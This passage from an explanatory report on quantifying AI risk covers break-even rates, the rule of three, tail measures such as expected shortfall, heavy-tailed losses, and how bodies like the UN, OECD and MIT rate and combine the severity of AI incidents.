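If the true rate were 0.5 per cent, B's expected loss would be $208,000, about half of A's, even though none of A's incidents costs more than $2,000. A would also have the higher expected loss at B's original rate of 2 per cent if A had more than 404 incidents a year. Whether a rare, severe event outweighs many small ones therefore depends on how likely it is and how much it would cost, compared with the number and cost of the small ones.

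### How long a clean record has to be

In practice the buyer won't know B's rate of severe events and may know only that none has happened yet. The length of that clean record limits how high the rate could plausibly be.

A system-year is one customer using the system for one year. If severe events occur at a rate of r per system-year, the chance of n system-years passing without one is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, so a rate higher than about 3/n would have produced at least one event with more than 95 per cent probability. After n system-years without an event, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

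To show that B's rate is below break-even, the buyer needs 3/n to be less than 0.0098. That takes at least 306 system-years with no severe event, or about 60 customers with five clean years each. Five clean years from a single customer give an upper limit of 0.6 events a year, about 60 times the break-even rate.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule gives an upper limit, so reading it as an estimate may make an unseen side effect seem more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that when a record shows no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it.

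Much more data is needed when the event is very rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

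Measuring a rate takes far more data than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. By the same arithmetic, measuring B's severe event rate that precisely would take about 4,800 system-years if the rate is 2 per cent.

Driverless fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the 275 million in the RAND calculation. But that distance is enough only if nobody has died. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. In its figures to March 2026, Waymo compared its cars with human drivers on crashes that caused serious injury or death, but not on fatal crashes alone. It said it had not yet driven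 far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes.

### When customers share the same fault

The rule of three assumes that every system-year is an independent trial with the same chance of failure, but software updates can change that chance. Waymo, for example, combines the miles driven by all its software versions because splitting them up would leave too little data for each. The combined record describes the average of those versions, so it may be a poor guide to the latest one. Waymo assesses each new version separately before releasing it.

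Trials are less likely to be independent for AI systems, because many customers often rely on the same underlying model. Suppose 300 customers each use B's system for one year without a severe event. The buyer has 300 independent trials if the severe event would come from separate mistakes in how each customer set up the system, but only one if it would come from a faulty update that reaches everyone at once. A fault triggered by an unusual input is somewhere in between, because more customers give it more chances to appear.

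The same problem affects insurance. An insurer normally relies on only a few customers having claims in the same year. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that when a shared model fails, every insured customer who depends on it can have a claim at once. Customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover that outcome.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for the risk that remains. Let q be the probability that the shared model fails in a given year. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

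q(1 − q) × (average loss if the shared model fails − average loss if it doesn't)²

The formula does not include the number of customers, so adding customers cannot reduce this variance. With 100 customers whose severe events were independent, the standard deviation of B's average loss per customer would be about $570,000, a tenth of the figure for a single customer. If one shared fault caused all the severe events, the standard deviation would be about $5.6 million regardless of the number of customers. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments, so shared faults are a realistic concern.

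### Measuring the worst years

Expected loss averages good and bad years together. A buyer may also want to know how bad the bad years could be. Two measures of this are common in finance and insurance.

Value at risk is the amount that a buyer's yearly loss will not exceed in a chosen percentage of years. If the 95 per cent value at risk is $1 million, the buyer will lose $1 million or less in at least 95 years out of 100. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst years, such as the worst 5 per cent. Xu and colleagues, among others, call it conditional value at risk.

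| | Supplier A | Supplier B, severe event rate 2% | Supplier B, severe event rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $400,000 | $808,000 | $208,000 |
| 95% value at risk | about $447,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 99% value at risk | about $467,000 | about $40 million | $20,000 |
| 95% expected shortfall | about $459,000 | about $16 million | about $4 million |

By 95 per cent value at risk, B looks almost 30 times safer than A. The severe event happens in just under 2 per cent of years, so it falls within the worst 5 per cent of years, which the measure leaves out. At 99 per cent, B's value at risk rises from $16,000 to about $40 million. A supplier allowed to choose the percentage could therefore make its system look safe.

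Expected shortfall includes the severe event at either percentage. Of the worst 5 per cent of years, nearly two-fifths contain a $40 million loss and the rest contain only minor ones, so the average loss is about $16 million.

When B's severe event rate is 0.5 per cent, B has about half of A's expected loss but nearly nine times its expected shortfall, so the two measures rank A and B differently. An organisation that could easily absorb a $40 million loss might reasonably choose B, while one with $10 million in reserves might prefer A, accepting a higher average loss to avoid the risk of bankruptcy. At a rate of 2 per cent, the second organisation would have about a 10 per cent chance of bankruptcy within five years if it chose B.

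Xu and colleagues combine the two measures in a price by adding a margin and some fraction of the 95 per cent expected shortfall to the expected loss. Without the margin, a buyer comparing A with the lower-risk version of B would prefer A if that fraction were above about 5.4 per cent. The fraction a buyer chooses reflects how much they would pay to avoid very bad years.

Pricing a failure doesn't make it less likely, and insurance only moves the loss to someone else, so Xu and colleagues also tested controls that act before the harm occurs. They took 1,000 records of a coding agent's actions and had a person review an action, or ran it in an isolated environment, only when the expected saving was greater than the cost. These controls reduced the expected shortfall by 72 per cent. The researchers used their own rules to assign the losses, because there is no history of insurance claims for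 AI agents yet. The result therefore illustrates the method, but a buyer should not expect the same reduction.

### Why past averages mislead

A buyer might try to avoid this modelling by asking each supplier for its average annual loss so far. This works well for A, because even one year's total will usually be within about 15 per cent of the true average.

Averaging past losses hardly works for B, because no five-year record from one customer could give an average close to the true figure of $808,000 a year. There is a 90 per cent chance that the record contains no severe event, in which case the average is about $8,000 a year, or 1 per cent of the true figure. If one severe event has occurred, the average is about $8 million a year, which is about ten times the true figure.

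A rare loss can outweigh many small ones when a few very large losses make up much of the total. Such losses are heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size increases. The Actuarial Community's course includes data from the Wisconsin Property Fund, which insured public property. In 2010, 403 of its policyholders had losses. The median loss per policyholder was $9,378, but the mean was $90,966. A single claim of $12.9 million made up about 35 per cent of the fund's total. Without that claim, the mean would have been about $59,000.

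Suppose an analyst could see the losses of only 100 of these policyholders, chosen at random. Three times out of four, the sample would miss the largest claim, and its mean would be around $59,000, well below the true mean. When the sample did include that claim, its mean would be around $188,000, which is far too high.

A common mathematical model of heavy tails is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible loss, the probability that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is

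P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

The number α (alpha) determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. When α is 1.2, the worst 1 per cent of incidents cause about 46 per cent of all losses, and a sample of 50 incidents has a 60 per cent chance of including none of them. When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so the sample average settles much more slowly than usual. When α is 1 or less, even the expected loss is infinite and the sample average never settles. Real losses have some upper limit, but it may be too high to make much difference to a sample of ordinary size.

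Trout and colleagues suspect that losses from AI are becoming more heavy-tailed. They estimate that from 2023 to 2025, recorded incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the period. Over a similar period, the largest losses seemed to grow. In 2022, a well-known case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have also brought wrongful death suits against AI companies.

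If both trends are real, AI as a whole is becoming less like Supplier A and more like Supplier B. The evidence for the second trend is weaker, because it consists of a few prominent cases. The largest loss on record also tends to rise as use grows, even if each use is no more dangerous, because there are more chances for an extreme loss. Trout and colleagues say the data behind the falling incident rate are too noisy and cover too short a time to support strong conclusions. Trout, the lead author, also works for a company that insures AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

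### The tiny-probability objection

If one rare loss can outweigh hundreds of common ones, a critic can make almost any system look unacceptable by imagining a large enough loss. Suppose the critic claims that A's system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $400 billion disaster. This adds $400,000 to A's expected loss, doubling it. If the critic says one in 100,000 instead, the addition is $4 million, and A looks more than five times as bad as B. No realistic amount of testing could tell these two probabilities apart, but the choice of supplier depends on which one the critic guesses.

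Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. He almost certainly won't pay, but if the promised reward is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability that he will seems to make handing over the wallet worthwhile.

The objection shows that a buyer shouldn't simply multiply a guessed probability by a guessed loss and act on the answer, but not that the buyer should ignore rare losses. B's severe event is also rare, but its break-even rate is about 1 per cent a year, and a few hundred system-years of good records could provide real evidence about whether the event happens more often than that.

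The imagined disaster also may not affect the buyer's choice between A and B. If both use the same model for the same work, the disaster may be equally likely with either, and would then add the same amount to both expected losses. The critic would need some reason to think this danger is greater with A. The disaster could still matter in deciding whether to use any such system.

Break-even analysis helps because the buyer only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the rate at which the decision changes. The table shows how that rate depends on the size of B's severe loss, with everything else in the example unchanged.

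| Cost of B's severe event | Break-even rate per year | System-years without a severe event needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 9.8% | about 31 |
| $40 million | 0.98% | about 306 |
| $400 million | 0.098% | about 3,060 |
| $4 billion | 0.0098% | about 30,600 |

In the first two rows, a supplier with many customers might have enough experience to settle the matter. In the last row it almost certainly won't, and the buyer will have to rely on other evidence, such as an engineer's explanation of why the failure can't happen or a safeguard that limits the damage. The buyer can use break-even analysis to see when a clean record is not enough.

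Another reply is to use ranges instead of single guesses. Suppose the available evidence puts B's severe event rate between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent a year and its cost between $20 million and $60 million. B's expected loss is then between $28,000 and $308,000, which is lower than A's throughout the range. If the rate could be as high as 3 per cent, B's expected loss could reach $1.8 million. The buyer then can't tell which supplier is better on average, and it may be worth paying for more evidence before deciding.

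Someone still has to justify the range. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that too few AI catastrophes have occurred to estimate from directly, and suggests using comparable events such as cloud outages and faulty software releases. Researchers are also developing tests for rare failures in language models. For example, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long responses. If the range is too wide to be useful, the buyer can decline to give an estimate, as Mengesha and colleagues do. The risk remains, but declining is better than hiding the uncertainty in an average.

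The buyer can also state in advance how much risk it will accept. It might refuse any system with more than a 1 per cent chance a year of a loss above $10 million. B fails this test if its severe event rate is 2 per cent and passes if the rate is 0.5 per cent. The critic's disaster doesn't affect the result, because its probability is far below the limit whether it is one in a million or one in 100,000.

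A limit of this kind has the same weakness as value at risk, because a loss that is improbable enough passes however large it is. A limit on expected shortfall would take the size into account, but it would bring back the original objection, since the one-in-a-million disaster would raise A's expected shortfall from about $459,000 to about $8.5 million. No measure can both respond fully to the size of very improbable losses and be unaffected by guesses about them. The buyer has to judge which problem is worse for the decision at hand, and should say so.

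It also matters whose losses the limit covers. A company with $5 million in assets can't lose more than $5 million. If it counts only its own losses, B's expected loss is $108,000 a year even at the higher severe event rate, and B looks much better than A. Other people would bear the remaining $35 million of each severe event.

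## How the severity of a harm is rated

The comparison of Suppliers A and B began with a price for each failure. Nobody has a reliable price for a wrongful prison sentence or a suicide, so assessors often describe the harm and assign it a severity level instead. The main factors they consider come from human rights practice.

### Scale, scope and irremediability

In 2011, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, a non-binding standard of conduct for companies. Under the commentary to Principle 14, "severity of impacts will be judged by their scale, scope and irremediable character".

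The United Nations explains these terms in *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), its guide to interpreting the principles. Scale is the gravity of the harm, and scope is the number of people it reaches. Irremediability means any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before the harm. Money counts as a remedy only as far as it does this, so a refund can make up for an overcharge, but compensation can't return two years spent in prison.

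The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* of February 2026 advises companies on finding and dealing with harm linked to their systems. It applies the same factors to AI and illustrates each with a case.

| Factor | One of the OECD's examples |
|---|---|
| Scale | An AI system determines the length of criminal sentences |
| Scope | Biased recommendations in a welfare service lead to thousands of families losing financial aid |
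| Irremediability | A chatbot recommends that a user commit self-harm or harm other people |

According to the United Nations, one factor is enough to make a harm severe, although grave or widespread harms are often hard to remedy as well. A prisoner whose sentence is two years too long has suffered a severe harm even if the system made no other mistake. The OECD's examples of scope also include data centres that use too much water where local supplies are at risk. The loss to each household may be small, but it affects a whole community.

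A harm can become harder to remedy while an organisation decides what to do. The United Nations gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers, who may have to move away to find other work if the company delays. Similarly, a benefits office that wrongly stops a family's payments can fully correct the mistake in the first week, but not after the family has lost its home.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed check of irreversibility as part of a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They ask in turn whether anyone can contain the harm, regain control of the system, restore the system's technical state and restore the affected society. An organisation may manage the first three but be unable to restore the society.

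### How much likelihood should count

An organisation that can't deal with every risk at once has to decide which to address first. The United Nations and the OECD give different advice on how much the probability of a harm should affect that decision.

The United Nations says that when human rights are at risk, "severity is the predominant factor", and that the low probability of a severe impact "alone cannot justify reducing the priority of efforts to mitigate the risk". Under Principle 24, a company should start with the most severe impacts and those that could not be remedied after a delay, then deal with all the others in order of severity. Severity is relative to the other impacts the company has identified, so a company with only mild impacts still has to start with the worst of them.

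The main argument for addressing irreversible harms, such as death, first is that a company can repair reversible ones later. The people at risk also suffer most of the consequences if the company postpones the wrong problem.

It is less clear how strictly the United Nations means the rule. A checklist in its guide treats any potentially severe impact as a priority "regardless of its probability", but according to the glossary, probability may help set the order in some circumstances. Taken literally, the checklist would put any imaginable catastrophe ahead of every fault that is already hurting people. On a more workable reading, which relies on the word "alone", improbability by itself can't move a grave harm down the list, but a company may have grounds to wait if the harm is unlikely and the company could undo most of it.

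The OECD ranks risks by severity and likelihood together. In its example, a developer faces one improbable but very severe risk and another that is very likely but milder. The developer should be able to show that it is considering and monitoring both, and can respond to whichever it "considers most significant at that time". The OECD gives no formula for combining the two factors, but it expects a credible process with time-bound targets and encourages companies to be open about their criteria.

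Suppose a benefits office has one engineer and two faults to fix. One fault delays 300 payments a year. The other has about a 1 per cent chance each year of causing false fraud accusations against several hundred families. Under the United Nations' rule, the engineer should fix the second fault first. Under the OECD's rule, the office could choose either order if it had good reasons and kept watching both faults.

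The OECD's approach lets the office help people who would otherwise certainly suffer. It also makes it easier for the office to choose the cheaper repair and justify the choice afterwards. The United Nations' rule makes this harder, though the office can still evade the rule by rating the false accusations as less severe than they are.

Assessors who rate both likelihood and scope also have to avoid counting the same fact twice. In one of the OECD's examples of a likely harm, 20 per cent of a chatbot's users report that it shares violent content. If the chatbot has a million users, that one figure gives both a likelihood of 20 per cent for each user and a scope of 200,000 people. Assessors can avoid this double counting by defining likelihood as the chance that a fault occurs during the year, and scope as the number of people it reaches if it does.

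The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* is a non-binding method for assessing how AI systems may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, approved the general method in February 2025 and supporting questions and examples in February 2026. The method considers a harm's scale, scope and reversibility alongside its probability.

The questions in the *HUDERIA Model* (2025) help assessors identify features of a system that could affect any of these factors. They cover how many people the system could reach, for how long, and whether those people include children or others in vulnerable situations. (In one question, "scale" means local, national or global reach, which the United Nations would call scope.) The Council pays special attention to children because they are less able to give informed consent or seek redress, and because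 the effects on them can last a long time.

Its examples of reach range from a chatbot at a charity with 60 employees to an identity platform that controls over 50 million people's access to social protection. The chatbot tells survivors of domestic violence about their legal rights and nearby shelters. Its reach is small, but a wrong answer could send a survivor back to a violent home, so an assessor who considered only the number of users would badly underrate the risk.

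### A scale with five levels

The AI Incident Tracker, which classifies entries from the AI Incident Database, rates harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, explains that he built the scale by adding measurable criteria to Hoffmann and Frase's categories of harm. It originally covered ten types:

- physical harm, meaning injury or death
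- financial loss
- property damage
- disruption of infrastructure
- harm to the environment
- loss of privacy
- discrimination and other unequal treatment
- violations of human and civil rights
- harm to democratic norms
- offensive, false or malicious content

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the tracker, has since added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which concerns people's knowledge and beliefs.

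MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave the ten-type version to experts in a survey about future risks from AI. The table shows slightly shortened versions of its criteria for four of the types.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Human and civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data | No impact or limited restrictions |
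| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands to millions |
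| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Complete abolition of rights |

The levels are wide enough that losses of $2 million and $90 million are both rated "substantial". A loss of $50 billion falls in a gap between levels 4 and 5. The names can also be misleading. If a self-driving car leaves a passenger paralysed, the physical harm is rated "minor" because nobody died.

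The scale explicitly includes reversibility only in its criteria for environmental damage. It rates financial loss by the total amount, so $900,000 that a bank can recover from its insurer gets the same rating as $900,000 that 300 pensioners never get back.

Mylius does not claim that a given level is equally bad for every type of harm. A level 3 privacy breach could expose the email addresses of 35,000 people, while a level 3 physical harm could kill dozens. Anyone who converts the levels into numbers and adds them up has to decide how different types of harm compare.

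### Rating an exposed database

Gomez and colleagues describe an incident at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work like passwords for software. An assessor could rate the severity of this incident in six steps.

1. **Separate what happened from what could have happened.** The researchers obtained the data. The larger danger was that criminals would find the same database and use the tokens.
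2. **Go through the types of harm.** Nothing in the account suggests injuries, financial loss or damage to property, so these stay at level 1. The main harm was to privacy.
3. **Compare the facts with the criteria.** The email addresses could identify more than 1,000 people but fewer than a million, which points to level 3. An assessor could also argue for level 1, on the grounds that security researchers had made a contained breach of basic data. Treating each token as a separate person would give level 4, but one person may hold many tokens.
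4. **Choose an overall level.** MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level when a risk could cause several types of harm. If the assessor accepts level 3 for privacy, the incident as a whole is also at level 3.
5. **Check what can be undone.** The company can close the database, lock out intruders and issue new tokens. If anyone else copied the email addresses, it can't get them back. The privacy criteria don't cover this, so the assessor should record it next to the rating.
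6. **Rate the potential harm separately.** Criminals with the tokens might have taken over accounts and reached private data on more than a million people, which would be level 4.

Gomez and colleagues put the actual harm at level 2 or 3 and the potential harm at level 4 or 5. Level 5 is hard to justify by the criteria in the table, because it requires something like a $100 billion loss or a global loss of privacy.

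### How well raters agree

In this example, a careful assessor could defend a privacy rating of 1, 3 or 4. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test of how much raters disagree in practice.

Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and classified the incidents independently. They used the same instructions as the tracker's language model and no outside information. They then discussed their differences and reached a consensus rating. The Initiative compared eight language models' ratings with that consensus.

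It measured agreement on severity with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of the kappa statistic that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the raters' levels) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

A two-level disagreement therefore counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. As with ordinary kappa, 1 means perfect agreement. Before their discussion, the two reviewers' agreement on severity was 0.31, or "fair" on the Initiative's scale. Their agreement was 0.56, or "moderate", when they assigned the incidents to the EU AI Act's risk levels.

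The score of 0.31 may make the disagreement sound worse than it was. Each reviewer gave ten severity ratings per incident, one for each type of harm. Few incidents cause all ten types, so most ratings were probably "negligible", and the reviewers would often have agreed by chance. Suppose they both chose level 1 in 87 cases out of 100, both chose level 2 in three, and disagreed in the other ten, five each way. They would agree 90 per cent of the time but have a kappa of only 0.32. Even so, most of their disagreements would be about cases where at least one of them saw more than negligible harm, which are the cases that matter to an auditor.

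The models' results varied by category.

| What the raters classified | Ratings compared | Models' agreement with the consensus, relative to agreement between the two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | 100 | Several models matched or exceeded it |
| Cause | 30 | All eight exceeded it |
| Domain of risk, such as discrimination | 10 | Most were close to it |
| Subdomain of risk | 10 | Some fell short, by about one incident |
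| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Four of the eight did worse than chance |

The comparison somewhat favors the models. The human benchmark measures how well one reviewer agreed with another, while the models' scores measure how well they agreed with a consensus. Discussion probably removed some of each reviewer's mistakes, so an equally skilled rater would tend to agree more with the consensus than with either reviewer alone. The benchmark of 0.31 is also a low standard to match.

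The sample is too small to support fine distinctions. In the categories with ten ratings, changing one rating moves the rate of exact agreement by 10 percentage points. Severity has 100 ratings, but they come from ten incidents, and a reviewer who misunderstood one report could have got several ratings wrong. The Initiative also chose the incidents to cover every domain of risk, so they aren't a random sample of the database.

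After the first round, the Initiative clarified its instructions on the EU risk levels. With the new wording, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human benchmark in all five categories. But the Initiative had written the clarifications after studying errors on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. The Initiative plans a larger study that will hold back some incidents for testing.

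The models also differed in how often they repeated their own answers. Over three runs, Opus 4.6 was consistent 94 per cent of the time on average across the five categories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69 per cent. Haiku was still among the three models that most clearly beat the human benchmark on severity, but a model this inconsistent could give a different result on the next run.

In earlier spot checks of the tracker, Mylius estimated that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. Differences were more common for types of harm without numerical criteria. A difference of one level can matter a lot, because levels 2, 3 and 4 for financial loss each cover a hundredfold range.

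### Harms that are difficult to rate

The original ten types of harm did not include psychological harm. Gomez and colleagues found that this caused problems in two of their test cases, psychological harm from chatbots and sexualised deepfakes that people made with the image generator Grok. The main harms in these cases were distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity, none of which matched the criteria. Both cases reached level 3 for several types of harm but did not reach level 4 for any, although regulators had treated them as severe.

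They still escalated both cases at a step of their framework that requires level 4, and elsewhere they rated the deepfakes, taken together, at level 4 or 5. They seem to have relied on their overall judgement where the written criteria gave a lower rating. That judgement may well have been right, but another team using the same criteria could have stopped at level 3. A separate category for psychological harm helps, but raters still need a way to rate an incident that does substantial harm of several types at once.

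Gomez and colleagues also propose adjusting severity ratings for how vulnerable the affected people are. A chatbot that encourages a delusion may do little harm to most users but great harm to someone with psychosis. Some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental health risk, but they don't use this information to rate incidents.

Violations of rights are also hard to rate. Levels 2 and 3 both refer to thousands of people, so a rater has to distinguish "severe restrictions" from "major" violations. The scale can also underrate grave harm to one person, because its criteria include the number of victims. If a faulty system sends one innocent person to prison for ten years, neither level 2 nor level 3 fits, and level 1 is plainly wrong. Under the United Nations' approach, the gravity of that harm would be enough to make it severe.

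Harm that nobody has noticed yet is easily mistaken for no harm. In the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative uses "negligible" both for minor harm and for incidents with no reported harm of that type. If a hiring program unfairly rejects applicants who never learn why, their losses may not appear in any report. An organisation rating its own incidents could add an "unknown" category and set a date to reassess the incidents in it.

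An earlier severity scale in the AI Incident Database included near misses. It rated harm "severe" if a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were. This captured danger that a rating of actual harm would miss, but it gave a fatal crash and a narrow escape the same label. Two separate ratings, as in the Moltbook example, avoid both problems.

### Whom to consult

People who suffer a harm often know about consequences that the organisation doesn't. The benefits office may rate a payment that arrives a day late as negligible because a clerk can correct it for €40, but a claimant without savings may miss her rent that day and have to pay a penalty. Managers can also rate a harm as more severe than claimants do, as when they worry about an embarrassing spelling mistake that claimants hardly notice in a letter.

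The United Nations advises companies to consult potentially affected people directly, allowing for language and other barriers. If this isn't possible, they can turn to independent experts, human rights defenders or other civil society groups. Companies should pay special attention to people at greater risk of being vulnerable or marginalised, and repeat the assessment regularly, including before major changes to the operation.

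The OECD adds workers and trade unions to the list and recommends consultation before and during a project. It suggests letting some of those affected take part in or review tests of an AI system. It also recommends asking them how to prioritise risks, which gives them a say in which risks the organisation deals with first as well as how it describes the harm.

For systems that affect children, the Council of Europe warns of additional risks if assessors don't engage properly with children or those responsible for them, such as parents, guardians and child protection advocates.

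Claimants who are consulted can explain what a missed payment does to them, but they usually can't estimate how often the software will cause one. The people who respond may also differ from those worst affected, since a family that has lost its home is hard to reach by letter. Advice agencies and housing charities may be able to provide some of the missing information.

If the office rates late payments at level 1 and claimants rate them at level 2, the assessor should record both ratings and the reasons for them. An average of 1.5 would not show that claimants missed rent because of late payments, which the office could prevent by paying urgent claims by hand.

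## Combining severity ratings into totals and thresholds

An assessor who has rated several hundred incidents from level 1 to level 5 usually wants to combine the ratings into something a manager can act on, such as one score for each supplier. The ratings alone aren't enough for this because they only rank harms. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Anyone who adds up the incidents therefore has to choose a severity weight for each level, which is the amount each incident at that level adds to the total.

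### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose two systems were used equally last year, and one caused 20 minor incidents (level 2) while the other caused a single severe one (level 4).

| Weights for levels 1 to 4 | 20 minor incidents | One severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 10, 50 | 20 × 3 = 60 | 50 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 20 × 10 = 200 | 1,000 |

The system with 20 minor incidents is slightly worse under the first set of weights, but the system with one severe incident is five times worse under the second. Both sets respect the order of the levels, so we can't tell from the ratings which set is right. The ranking depends on how many minor incidents are as bad as one severe incident. That number is about 17 under the first set and 100 under the second, and the ranking switches at 20.

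Using the level numbers themselves as weights is also a choice, and it gives strange results. Two minor incidents would count as much as one severe incident. For physical harm on the five-level scale, two non-fatal injuries would equal a disaster with mass casualties.

Sometimes the order is enough. Let N₁ be the number of incidents at level 1 or above, N₂ the number at level 2 or above, and so on. With weights w₁ to w₄, the total is

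w₁N₁ + (w₂ − w₁)N₂ + (w₃ − w₂)N₃ + (w₄ − w₃)N₄

If the weights rise with severity, every bracket is positive, so a system with more incidents than another at or above every level has the higher total whatever the exact weights. For example, twelve minor incidents and two severe ones are worse than ten minor and one severe. In the table's example, one system has more incidents at level 2 or above and the other has more at level 4 or above, so which total is higher depends on the weights.

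An organisation can base its weights on money where harms have a price. On the five-level scale, each level of financial loss from 2 to 4 covers amounts about 100 times larger than the level below. Weights proportional to the losses would make one severe loss equal to about 10,000 minor ones, a much steeper scale than either set of weights in the table. For other harms, the organisation can ask affected people how many minor incidents they would accept to avoid one severe incident. Their answers will probably differ a lot, and their spread gives a reasonable range of weights to test.

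### A weighted trend in vehicle incidents

Abraham and colleagues applied weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50 to the same 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents that they compared with California's collision reports. Of these, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe. They added up the weights for each month from July 2014 to February 2025, then fitted one straight line to the monthly scores and another to the unweighted monthly counts.

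The paper describes the count as flat, with a slope of 0.006 incidents a month (p = 0.775). The weighted score rose by 0.011 a month (p = 0.078), which just misses the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. The paper concludes that incidents may be becoming more serious even though they are no more frequent, and it recommends continued monitoring.

The evidence for this is weak. Since 96 per cent of the incidents are in the two lowest levels, the weighted score is mostly a count in which minor incidents count three times. The weight of 50 had no effect because no incident was at level 4. The three substantial incidents contribute 30 of the 180 points in the series. They were a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and the Cruise car dragging a pedestrian.

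The ratings also came from a field for an incident's overall impact on national security rather than harm to people, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that known fatal crashes were not coded as severe. Two of these, a Tesla crash in May 2016 and an Uber test car's crash in March 2018, happened in the first half of the period. Recoding just these two as severe would therefore change the weighted slope from +0.011 to about −0.005, turning the apparent rise into a slight fall.

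The finding that the count stayed flat is also doubtful. The reported p-value of 0.775 may be an error, because a slope of 0.006 over 128 months should have a p-value below 0.01, given how much the monthly counts varied. In another model in the same paper, the count rises significantly (p = 0.007). Relative to their averages, the count grew by about 1 per cent a month and the weighted score by about 0.8 per cent, so there is no sign here that the typical incident was getting worse.

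Better severity ratings would help more here than better weights. Abraham and colleagues suggest that future reporting use validated scales such as KABCO, which classifies road crashes by the worst injury, from property damage alone to death.

### Starting from the worst harm

A weighted sum can also mislead within a single incident, when several modest harms add up to more than one grave harm. Singh, in *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification with Diminishing-Contribution Context Modeling*, proposes a way to prevent this for AI security incidents:

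1. Give each type of harm in the incident a weight, and take the highest as the base score.
2. Add half the combined weight of the other harms, up to a fixed cap.
3. Add points for the circumstances of the attack, halving the contribution of each successive one, up to another cap.
4. Multiply the result by whichever is larger, a factor for the number of people affected or a factor for how far the damage spread.
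5. Reduce the score if the evidence is weak or the investigation is incomplete.

Suppose one incident involves a single severe harm with a weight of 50, and another involves six substantial harms, each with a weight of 10. A plain sum gives 50 and 60. If the cap in the second step is 15, Singh's first two steps give 50 and 25. The second incident still scores more than the 10 it would get if the assessor counted only its worst harm. This is useful for cases like the Grok deepfakes, which did several types of substantial harm.

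Using the larger factor in the fourth step also avoids counting the same spread of harm twice. The last step is harder to defend, because a supplier could lower its score by investigating badly. An assessor could instead leave the score unchanged and report confidence separately beside it.

Singh published the method to prevent anyone from patenting it, and the publication describes a design rather than studying how well such scores work. The weights and caps remain matters of judgement. The method also scores one incident at a time, so an organisation still has to combine the scores. Extending the cap to a whole year's incidents would be a mistake, because once the total reached the cap, further wrongly stopped payments would add nothing to it, even if there were thousands of them.

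### Methods that use only the order

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to avoid weights. They argue that people may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss without agreeing on how much worse. Their measure, AIH, is meant to depend only on how harms rank in severity.

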